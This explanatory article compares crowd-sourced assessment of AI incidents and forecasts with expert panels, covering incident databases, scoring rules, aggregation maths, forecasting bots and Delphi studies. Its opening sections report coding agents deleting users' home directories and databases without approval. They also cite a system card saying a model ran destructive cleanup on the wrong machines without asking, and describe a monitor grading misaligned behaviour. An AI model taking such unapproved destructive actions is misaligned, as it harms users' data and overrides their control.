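# Crowd-sourced assessment of AI incidents and capabilities, compared with expert panels

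## What is pooled, and what makes one assessment better than another

Crowd-sourced assessment of artificial intelligence means collecting reports and judgements from many people to learn what harm AI systems have done, what they can do, and what they are likely to do next. Volunteers send news of failures to public databases, forecasters post probabilities on open platforms, and users vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The usual alternative is an expert panel, a group chosen for its knowledge of the subject that gives its judgements by a set procedure. Most direct comparisons between crowds and experts come from geopolitical forecasting and intelligence analysis, where someone can eventually check who was right. Applying those results to AI requires further argument.

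### One deletion, four tasks

On 10 July 2026, a coding agent, an AI model that runs commands on a computer by itself, deleted most of the personal files on the Mac of Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup. *Incident 1671*, an entry in the public AI Incident Database, outlines the case. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released the day before, and was partway through a cleanup task in a high-autonomy mode. A second agent, assigned to review, misread the setting that gives the location of the home directory, which holds a user's own files, and issued a command to erase the whole directory. Shumer stopped it too late to save most of his files.

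Learning from this case involves four separate jobs, and the first is noticing that it happened. The public knows about it because Shumer posted about it on X. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) gathered similar posts. The developer Bruno Lemos had lost a production database, and another developer, Joey Kudish, had lost files but had backups. OpenAI then looked into "a handful of reports", according to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for its Codex coding agent, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Most of the deletions happened when users had given the agent full access without turning on the sandbox, which confines an agent's commands to a safe area, or the automatic review of risky actions. Nobody knows how many people lost files and didn't post about it.

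The next step is describing and classifying, in which someone has to decide what happened, whether the AI system contributed to it, and whether Lemos's loss and Shumer's are one event or two. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* lists them as two. Lemos's agent emptied a live database because the project's test settings pointed to it, which is a different mistake from Shumer's. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, put multiple developers' complaints about files and databases into a single entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The number of incidents counted that July therefore depends partly on who filed them.

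Severity is a third matter, and the number of lost files is a poor guide to it. In September 2026 a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported losing about 48,000 live files and the stored history from which they could have been rebuilt, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how Claude deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes and his current syllabus, which he then recovered from Dropbox. The two agents made much the same kind of error, and the harm differed mainly because Baude had a copy elsewhere.

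The fourth job is to estimate how likely such events are in the future. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as writing that they happen "extremely rarely". That may well be true, but a handful of known cases cannot establish it. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how much the AI is used, and OpenAI is far better placed to know that than anyone reading posts on X.

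### Incidents, hazards and evaluations

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed, or allegedly contributed, to harm or near harm. An incident report is one account of such an event, such as a news article, a user's post or a submitted form. The record of Shumer's deletion has four incident reports attached. Three open with what users had written on social media and the fourth with OpenAI's confirmation, so they don't count as four independent observations.

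This usage follows the AI Incident Database, which records publicly documented allegations and does not adjudicate every claim (Atherton and McGregor, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, 2026). The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) instead requires actual harm, which can be harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment (definition reprinted by beSpacific). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the term as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses.

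Suppose that, in the July case, Shumer had seen the command and cut the power before any files were lost. Atherton and McGregor's rules would still count this as an incident, because an outside intervention prevented the harm. The OECD's definitions would class it only as a potential harm. If the agent's own automatic review had blocked the command, neither source would count an incident, since Atherton and McGregor usually exclude cases in which a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. Two databases can therefore have different totals even when they agree on the facts.

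A hazard is a condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database calls this an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, after a backlog had built up of submissions that described a danger but no event. They took the idea from computer security, which catalogues software vulnerabilities separately from the break-ins that exploit them, so that a flaw can be fixed before a break-in happens. One of their examples is a set of at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, which the editors had held back because none named a Palestinian whom the system had misidentified.

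OpenAI documented a hazard in GPT-5.6 Sol before any incident involving the model was known. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 9 July, warned that the model tended to assume an action was allowed unless it was clearly forbidden. The card also described a session in which a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them and ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

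A capability evaluation consists of a test of what an AI system can do and the conditions under which the testers ran it, since the result means little without those conditions. In a test described in the system card, OpenAI gave its models coding tasks in which a user's own changes were in the way, and measured whether a model could finish the task without overwriting them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on avoiding overwrites, and matched it on the combined measure of avoiding them and finishing the task. OpenAI had added prompts urging caution for earlier models, but trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. A respectable score on this test is compatible with what happened to Shumer a day later, because protecting a user's edits inside a project is a different problem from working out which folder a setting refers to.

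### Three kinds of pooling

People use "crowdsourcing" for at least three activities, which fail in different ways.

Report pooling means collecting accounts of events from many people in one place. It helps with the task of noticing, for which one good witness can be enough. A thousand developers who saw nothing do not outweigh one who lost a database. Having many contributors improves coverage, because they use different systems for different work. Pooled reports also supply the raw material for the other three tasks, which must be done separately.

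Judgement pooling means combining many people's estimates, ratings or votes into a single result. It can be used to classify an incident by reviewers' votes, to assess its severity by taking the median of their harm ratings, and to forecast by taking the mean of their probabilities. It cannot reveal an event that no contributor has heard of.

Joint drafting means that many people edit one shared text, as on a wiki. It works best for description, because one contributor may know what the command did, another may find the company's reply, and a third may notice that two articles are about the same loss. Joint drafting can also produce a written argument for a severity rating or a forecast, but the finished text doesn't show how many contributors believed each sentence, or how strongly, so their judgments can't be averaged.

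An expert panel can do any of the three things on this list, and a crowd can consist of experts, as in a survey of two thousand AI researchers. In everyday talk, "crowds versus experts" combines three separate variables, which are size, selection and procedure. Size is how many people take part. Selection is how they came to take part, whether by volunteering, by a record of accurate forecasts or by professional standing. Procedure is what they do, such as answering alone, arguing in a room or taking part in a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own.

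Suppose five security engineers who discuss each case rate deletions better than five hundred developers who answer alone. The engineers may have done better because they knew more or because they talked, and we cannot tell which from the result. To find out, we would have to let the developers talk or keep the engineers apart. Real panels rarely offer such a comparison. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, for instance, the OECD's definitions came out of more than 18 months of deliberation among an expert group and government policymakers. Nobody ran a second group under different rules. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that panels of domain experts judge whether a type of AI incident is spreading or under control. Their demonstration, on self-driving cars, is their own reading of the incident record. It suggests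 that informed readers can learn something useful from such a record, but it does not show what a panel's procedure would add.

### Measuring quality

Each of the four tasks needs its own yardstick.

A method is better at noticing events if it finds a larger share of those that really happen. If 200 users lost files to an agent in July and a database holds 10 of the cases, its share is 5%. The total of 200 has to come from a source that does not depend on volunteers, such as a company's logs or a compulsory reporting scheme. Without such a source, the share remains unknown even as the database grows.

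For describing and classifying incidents, the measure of quality is the share of records that are right. There is a tradeoff between this and the share of real events found, because a database that accepts every post on Reddit will catch more real events but also more mistaken or invented ones. A record can also be right in the sense that it matches its source or in the sense that the events it describes happened. The AI Incident Database's entry on the 48,000 lost files may reproduce the user's story faithfully, and the story may still be false. According to the entry, nobody has independently verified the account, and the original Reddit post is gone.

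Forecasts are judged by their accuracy once the outcome is known, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that the database will add another agent-caused deletion within a month scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. Some tournaments add up the squares for both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure.

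The score squares the error so that forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Overstating the probability to sound alarmed, or understating it to sound calm, makes the expected score worse.

Severity is harder, because usually no outcome arrives to settle it. Researchers mostly fall back on agreement between raters. Raw agreement flatters, since two people who label at random will often coincide, and kappa corrects for this:

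kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters sort 100 incident reports into "serious" and "minor" and agree on 80. If each rater calls half the reports serious, chance would produce 50 agreements, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa's correction for chance matters most when one label dominates. If both raters call 90 of the 100 reports minor, chance would produce 82 agreements, so agreeing on 80 gives a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

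But raters can agree and still be wrong. If two raters read the same article, and it omits that the user had backups, both may write "serious" and be mistaken. The OECD monitor's entry on the July deletions has a related weakness. An AI system wrote the reasoning for the label from a news article, and called the harm a direct consequence of the model's malfunction. The Indian Express, working from users' posts, thought there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. Running the OECD's classifier again on the same article would probably return the same label without adding any evidence.

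Agreement with a source that is already close to the truth is evidence of accuracy. Abraham and colleagues sorted 85 months of self-driving history into phases such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", once using the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the press, and once using the collision reports that California law requires companies to file. The two versions matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.062. Because the compulsory reports are the better record, the low agreement is evidence that the press-based record is a poor guide to these phases, at least when they are assigned by a statistical rule.

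Severity ratings can seldom be checked against a compulsory record. Some of what they cover is factual, such as how many hours the recovery took or what it cost, but the rest is a judgement of how bad the incident was. OpenAI's system card grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The only way to check such a rating is to ask users what they object to, which again means pooling judgements. The scale also grades the action and not the loss, so a deletion with backups and one without could both be rated level 3.

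Forecasts of common events can be checked against what happens, though not always. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model to predict how often it would misbehave. To test this method, OpenAI also applied it to GPT-5.5, whose real rates it could observe. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated at 15 or about 7. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published before GPT-5.5's release, because it had since changed its method.

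For rare catastrophes, there may never be an outcome to check an assessment against. Level 4 on OpenAI's scale is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has seen its monitor flag that level only in artificial cases built to test it, so nobody can say how well it would recognise a real one. Forecasts have the same problem. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of some AI disaster at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, a tenfold difference that could matter a great deal for policy. After a year without a disaster, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, a gap that any ordinary question in the same tournament would outweigh. Ten years without a disaster had a 90% chance of happening if the first forecaster is right and a 99% chance if the second is, so even a decade would barely favour the second. A disaster in the first year would count heavily against the second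 forecaster, but it would be a single event, and events with a 0.1% chance do sometimes happen.

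## When many judgements beat a few

Averaging many people's estimates helps because some are too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. How much averaging helps depends on how large the errors are and how far people share them.

### What averaging removes

Suppose three people estimate what share of the users who lost files to a coding agent had backups. They answer 20%, 50% and 65%, and a later survey of all those users shows the true share was 40%. The average of the three answers is 45%, which is closer to the true share than any single answer.

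For any set of estimates, the following identity holds:

(group average − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − group average)²

In words, the group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the estimates. In the example, the individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The squared distances from the group's answer are 625, 25 and 400, which average 350. The difference is 25, the square of the group's 5-point error. This holds because each person's error is their distance from the group average plus the group's error, and the distances above and below the average cancel out.

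Since the spread can't be negative, the squared error of a group's average is never larger than the average squared error of its members, but it can easily be larger than the best member's. The same is true of Brier scores, which are squared errors.

Recruiting people simply because they disagree can make a group's answer worse. If a fourth person joins the example and answers 95%, the spread more than doubles, from 350 to 731, but the average individual squared error rises by more, from 375 to 1,038. The group's answer moves to 57.5%, which is 17.5 points off.

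The identity describes one set of answers after the truth is known. Someone deciding in advance how many people to ask needs the expected error of an average of n estimates:

expected squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Here b is the bias that everyone shares, perhaps because they all learn about incidents from a press that prefers dramatic ones. The individual spread, σ, is the typical size of one person's error after removing that bias. The correlation, ρ, measures how closely two people's remaining errors are related. It is 0 if one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The formula assumes that all members have the same σ and all pairs the same ρ, which is only roughly true of real groups.

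The average of n estimates has variance (1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²], where the first term comes from each person's own error and the second from the error each pair shares. This simplifies to σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Only the (1 − ρ)/n term shrinks as people join, so the expected squared error can't fall below b² + ρσ². Both parts of this floor are correlated error, meaning error that contributors share and averaging does not remove. The b² part comes from a constant bias. If a group's estimates always run 10 points high, someone who compares them with outcomes can subtract the 10. The ρσ² part comes from shared mistakes whose direction changes from question to question, as when everyone reads an alarmist article about one incident and a complacent one about the next. Nobody can correct those without knowing the direction of each one.

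This example compares a small panel of experts with a large crowd and assumes no shared bias. The figures are invented, and "typical error" means the square root of the expected squared error.

| Group | σ (points) | ρ | Typical error of the average | Typical error with unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 6 | 12 | 0.3 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Crowd of 200 | 20 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Crowd of 200 | 20 | 0.05 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

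For the panel, the sum is 12² × (0.3 + 0.7/6) = 60, so its typical error is √60, or 7.7. The crowd with the same correlation does worse, and adding another million people would not change that. If the crowd's members make more independent errors, with ρ at 0.05, the crowd does much better than the panel, and just ten of its members would do slightly better. So once a crowd is large, it gains far more from independence and skill than from extra members. Shared bias can undo this gain. If everyone in the more independent crowd also leans 10 points the same way, its typical error rises back to 11.0.

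The same arithmetic gives an effective number of independent estimators, n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], which *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish. The 200 people with ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to about 3 independent estimators, and the 200 with ρ = 0.05 to about 18. This is why organisers often collect everyone's answers before sharing any of them with the group.

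### Majority votes

Many judgements about incidents are yes or no, such as whether the AI system contributed to the harm. The classic result for these is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. Suppose an odd number of people vote, their errors are independent, and each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

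Condorcet's jury theorem also implies that larger groups do worse when each person is less than 50% likely to be right. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 2% of the time, so asking one person would be better.

This matters even for reviewers who are usually right, because p can differ between cases. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time on three quarters of incidents, but only 20% of the time on the remaining quarter, where the press left out a crucial fact. One reviewer gets 65% of all cases right. The majority vote of a huge crowd is right on nearly all the well-reported cases and wrong on nearly all the misreported ones, so it gets about 75% right overall. The vote splits about 80 to 20 in both kinds of case, so readers can't use the margin to tell which verdicts are wrong.

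AI models voting on legal questions show something similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 independent voters were each right only 70% of the time, their majority would be right on about 95% of yes-or-no questions. The models were far from independent, because when several got a question wrong, on average 87% of those models picked the same wrong answer. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one.

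### Combining probabilities

Combining several people's probabilities into one forecast requires a rule. Suppose five people forecast whether the AI Incident Database will, within a month, record another deletion caused by an AI agent, and they answer 55%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 98%. The table shows the combined forecast under each of five common rules and the Brier score it would receive.

| Rule | Combined forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
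|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75.6% | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Median | 75.0% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Average of log-odds | 81.5% | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Average of log-odds, multiplied by 1.5 | 90.3% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Mean weighted by past accuracy | 67.9% | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The mean uses the value of every forecast and is hard to get badly wrong. The median ignores how far out the extreme forecasts are, so one careless or malicious participant has little effect on it. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, uses a median weighted toward recent forecasts for its public "community prediction" on yes-or-no questions.

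Averaging log-odds means converting each probability p to ln[p/(1 − p)], taking the mean and converting back. Under this method, the step from 98% to 99.9% is large because the odds rise from 49:1 to 999:1. If the fifth forecaster took that step, the log-odds result would rise from 81.5% to 89%, while the mean probability would barely change. A single forecast of 100% would make the log-odds result 100%, so anyone using this method has to cap extreme forecasts.

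Pushing the result away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising, makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence. If one forecaster knows that a new agent is about to come out, another has seen complaints on a developer forum and a third knows that the database's editors have a backlog, the three facts together justify more confidence than any one alone. But if all three have only read the same article, extremising counts it three times. The right multiplier therefore depends on ρ, which people rarely know. When Metaculus surveyed makers of forecasting bots in spring 2026, they disagreed about whether adjustments like this help.

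In the last row, the person who answered 55% is assumed to have the best record and gets half the weight, while each of the others gets an eighth. Cooke's method for expert panels also weights people by performance, using test questions with known answers. Weights can also come from a statistical model fitted to past forecasts. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 AI models on 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Douven fitted a logistic regression to the 160 older questions to get a weight for each model. On the 94 newer ones, the regression had a better Brier score than every individual model and every simple rule tested, including the mean, the median and the average of log-odds. A neural network did about as well, which suggests that the improvement came from the weights themselves.

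Past accuracy can mislead, though, because some of the models' training data may have included the answers to Douven's older questions. The large commercial models' lead over the small ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions that resolved after all the models' training had ended. The learned weights still worked, but ranking the models on the older questions alone would have partly reflected which answers they had memorized.

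The rule for combining forecasts matters little when they are near 50%, but for rare disasters it can matter more than the choice of forecasters. Suppose three people put the yearly chance of some AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 1% and 10%. The mean is 3.7%, the median is 1% and the average of log-odds gives about 0.5%. There is no record of past catastrophes to show which rule is best.

### Picking a small team from the crowd

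Keeping only the people with the best track records can also improve a crowd. In the crowd of 200 with ρ = 0.3, keeping ten people at random raises the typical error only from 11.0 points to 12.2. Keeping ten by track record lowers the error from 11.0 to 9.1 if their σ is 15 rather than 20.

The best recent evidence comes from FutureEval, a series of Metaculus tournaments in which AI forecasting bots compete against a team of ten human "Pros" selected for their records on the platform. A typical bot searches the news and asks one or more language models for a probability. Many bot makers are students and hobbyists. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of each team's forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), using the probability each team gave to what actually happened. Zero means the teams did equally well.

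In summer 2026, the ten best bots did much better as a team than all 274 bots together (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The ten scored −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All 274 scored −12.08, which is roughly what a team gets for saying 71% when the Pros say 80% and the event happens.

Comparing a team of selected bots with the Pros is fair only if the bots are selected on different questions from those in the final test. Otherwise, some bots make the team because they were lucky on those questions, and the team looks better than it is. Metaculus reports that in its spring 2026 tournament it ranked the bots on questions the Pros hadn't answered, then compared the teams on 99 others.

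In the spring results, averaging a few good forecasters probably helped. The top-ranked bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores got worse with more than ten bots and levelled off at around fifty. The differences among the small teams were too noisy to show an ideal size. Metaculus also suggests that ranking bots by overall score may leave out one that is excellent on a narrow subject, and that a team of complementary bots could do better still.

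These results are about software, and human crowds may differ in their skill and shared errors. The method also needs correct answers to check against, so it could help choose people to forecast next month's incident count but could rarely help choose people to rate severity.

### Why copies of a model add little

FutureEval had many bots, but they were not very different from one another. In spring, 65 of them were Metaculus's own, with the same prompt and mostly different language models. Asking one model several times adds even less variety. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reviews research in which psychologists found a similar limit in people. Averaging one person's repeated estimates helped less than averaging different people's, though it helped more if the person reconsidered from a different starting assumption.

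Models from different companies share errors too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now well out of date. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By Kish's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

That figure probably exaggerates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro measured error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two forecasters with nothing in common might both correctly put an event's chance at 70%. If it happens, both are 30 points too low, and if it doesn't, both are 70 points too high. Their errors match because the outcome was uncertain, and using different forecasters wouldn't remove that uncertainty. The Colombian law benchmark avoids this problem because its questions already had answers, and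 the models still chose the same wrong answers.

Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as possible causes of the shared errors, but the study couldn't separate them. Better models may not solve the problem, because earlier studies cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that errors were more correlated among more capable models. In incident work, "serious" ratings of a deletion from three leading models may therefore be only slightly better evidence than the same rating from one of them.

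A limited forecasting budget is better spent on several different models than on one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among models, using questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The best choice split them among GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and a model given extra training in forecasting, and taking all five from the strongest model was never best.

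People in a crowd could start making the same errors if they consult the same chatbots. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the AI models' predictions, but their general movement towards the truth was enough to explain this. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so the result is weak reassurance. The test also covered unusually skilled forecasters, who may be less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

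### AI forecasters and superforecasters

On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. The FutureEval bot team's score against the Pros rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best individuals still have an edge in FutureEval, where four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

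The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a continually updated test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions come from prediction platforms, and software generates the other half from data such as share prices and records of armed conflict. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of these, by the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from prediction platforms, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgement. Both sides of this comparison were pooled, since the human score is the median of a group's forecasts and Cassi's system combines several models.

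But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with AI systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to this and said nobody had checked whether the AI systems were mostly repeating market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but its second point is a good one. ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price for each of these questions, and that price pools the judgement of many traders.

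Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that a forecaster who simply submitted the market price would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, where always saying 50% earns 50. ForecastBench's own runs of standard AI models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, both lower than copying it would have scored. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters, who had also seen the price, and Cassi's system came closest to demonstrating an improvement, at about 5 and 6 points above the copying score. These results support rough parity between those two and show that most of the apparent forecasting skill on these questions came from the traders. FutureEval is less exposed to one form of copying, because Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

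Parity may not extend to conditional questions, such as how a law requiring companies to report incidents would change the number of deletions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. They expected AI to improve gradually and were preparing an experiment to measure the gap.

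## How expert panels assess AI risk

Many questions about AI risk have no market price to use as an estimate, and their outcomes won't be known soon enough to score forecasts. People who need an answer anyway often ask a panel of experts. Three well-known methods for running a panel are the Delphi study, Cooke's classical model and the IDEA protocol, which differ mainly in whether the experts talk to one another and how the organisers combine their answers.

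### Three procedures

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) outlines the usual steps. Experts receive the same briefing, and each writes down an estimate and the reasons for it without seeing anyone else's. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the numbers and arguments, including the arguments for outlying estimates. The experts then revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Because the experts don't know whose estimate is whose, they can't give a famous professor's more weight than a junior engineer's on the basis of reputation.

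In the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, the organisers test the experts before relying on them. Alongside the questions of interest, the organisers ask calibration questions from the same field, whose answers they already know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value as estimates of the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time.

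The organisers compare those shares (p) with the shares the expert achieved (s) over N questions:

mismatch = 2N × sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four ranges

The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would show at least this much mismatch by chance. The chi-squared distribution approximates this probability. A second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cutoff.

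IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, describe it as a relative of Delphi with more conversation. To estimate a probability, each expert first investigates alone and gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, in that order, so that the best estimate doesn't anchor the bounds. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. They might discover, for example, that only some of them count a file restored from backup as lost. Each then makes a second estimate anonymously. The experts don't have to reach a consensus, because the organisers combine these estimates with a formula, which can be a plain average or Cooke's weights.

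### Should better experts count for more?

As an invented example, suppose three experts each answer 20 calibration questions about AI incidents. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the number of correct answers falling in each of the four ranges would be 1, 9, 9 and 1. The organisers then ask the experts for the chance that coding agents will delete the files of more than 10,000 users next year.

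| Expert | Truth in each range | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 66% | 10% |
| B | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 1.6 | 34% | 30% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0% | 80% |

Expert B's mismatch is 4.0, and a perfectly calibrated person would do that badly or worse 27% of the time. The true answer fell outside Expert C's ranges on half the questions, instead of the expected tenth. C's ranges are the narrowest, but that doesn't make up for an accuracy score thousands of times lower than A's. Weighting the experts equally gives a combined answer of 40%, while Cooke's weights give 17%.

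But C may be the only one of the three who understands coding agents. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reports that Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe objected to Cooke's method on roughly these grounds. They argued that calibration questions mostly test skill at expressing uncertainty, so someone who knows little but is suitably vague can outscore a knowledgeable but overconfident specialist. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that he saw no reason why good calibration on the test questions wouldn't carry over to the real ones.

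Results from past panels mostly favour Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, examined 33 applications of the method between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, and the weighted combinations were generally more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones. Cross-validation is a fairer test. Researchers set the weights using some of the calibration questions and score the result on the rest, as Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* explains. Hanea and colleagues cite a cross-validation study in which performance weights beat equal weights in 54 of 73 panels.

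Asking experts for ranges may matter more than weighting the experts by performance. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 calibration questions. The baseline was the average of the experts' median estimates. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved on this baseline by 46%. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%.

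Cross-validation shows that skill carries over from one calibration question to another, but it can't show whether that skill extends to other kinds of question, such as the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

The largest recent panel on AI risk used Delphi without performance weights. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all three. In the later rounds, panellists saw histograms of the group's ratings along with anonymous comments and summaries of them.

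Panellists considered the next five years under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. For each risk and scenario, a panellist spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a spread of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 gives an average severity of 2.55, and the last 5 points mean a 5% chance of catastrophe.

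The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
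| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and none fell below 5%. Panellists thought AI users and the public were most vulnerable to these risks, and gave most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. They rated information, finance and national security as the sectors most exposed.

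"Catastrophic" here covers outcomes as different as more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, and the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. With a definition this broad, one panellist's 20% estimate may refer to expensive cybercrime and another's to a pandemic. The probabilities for different risk categories also can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several of them.

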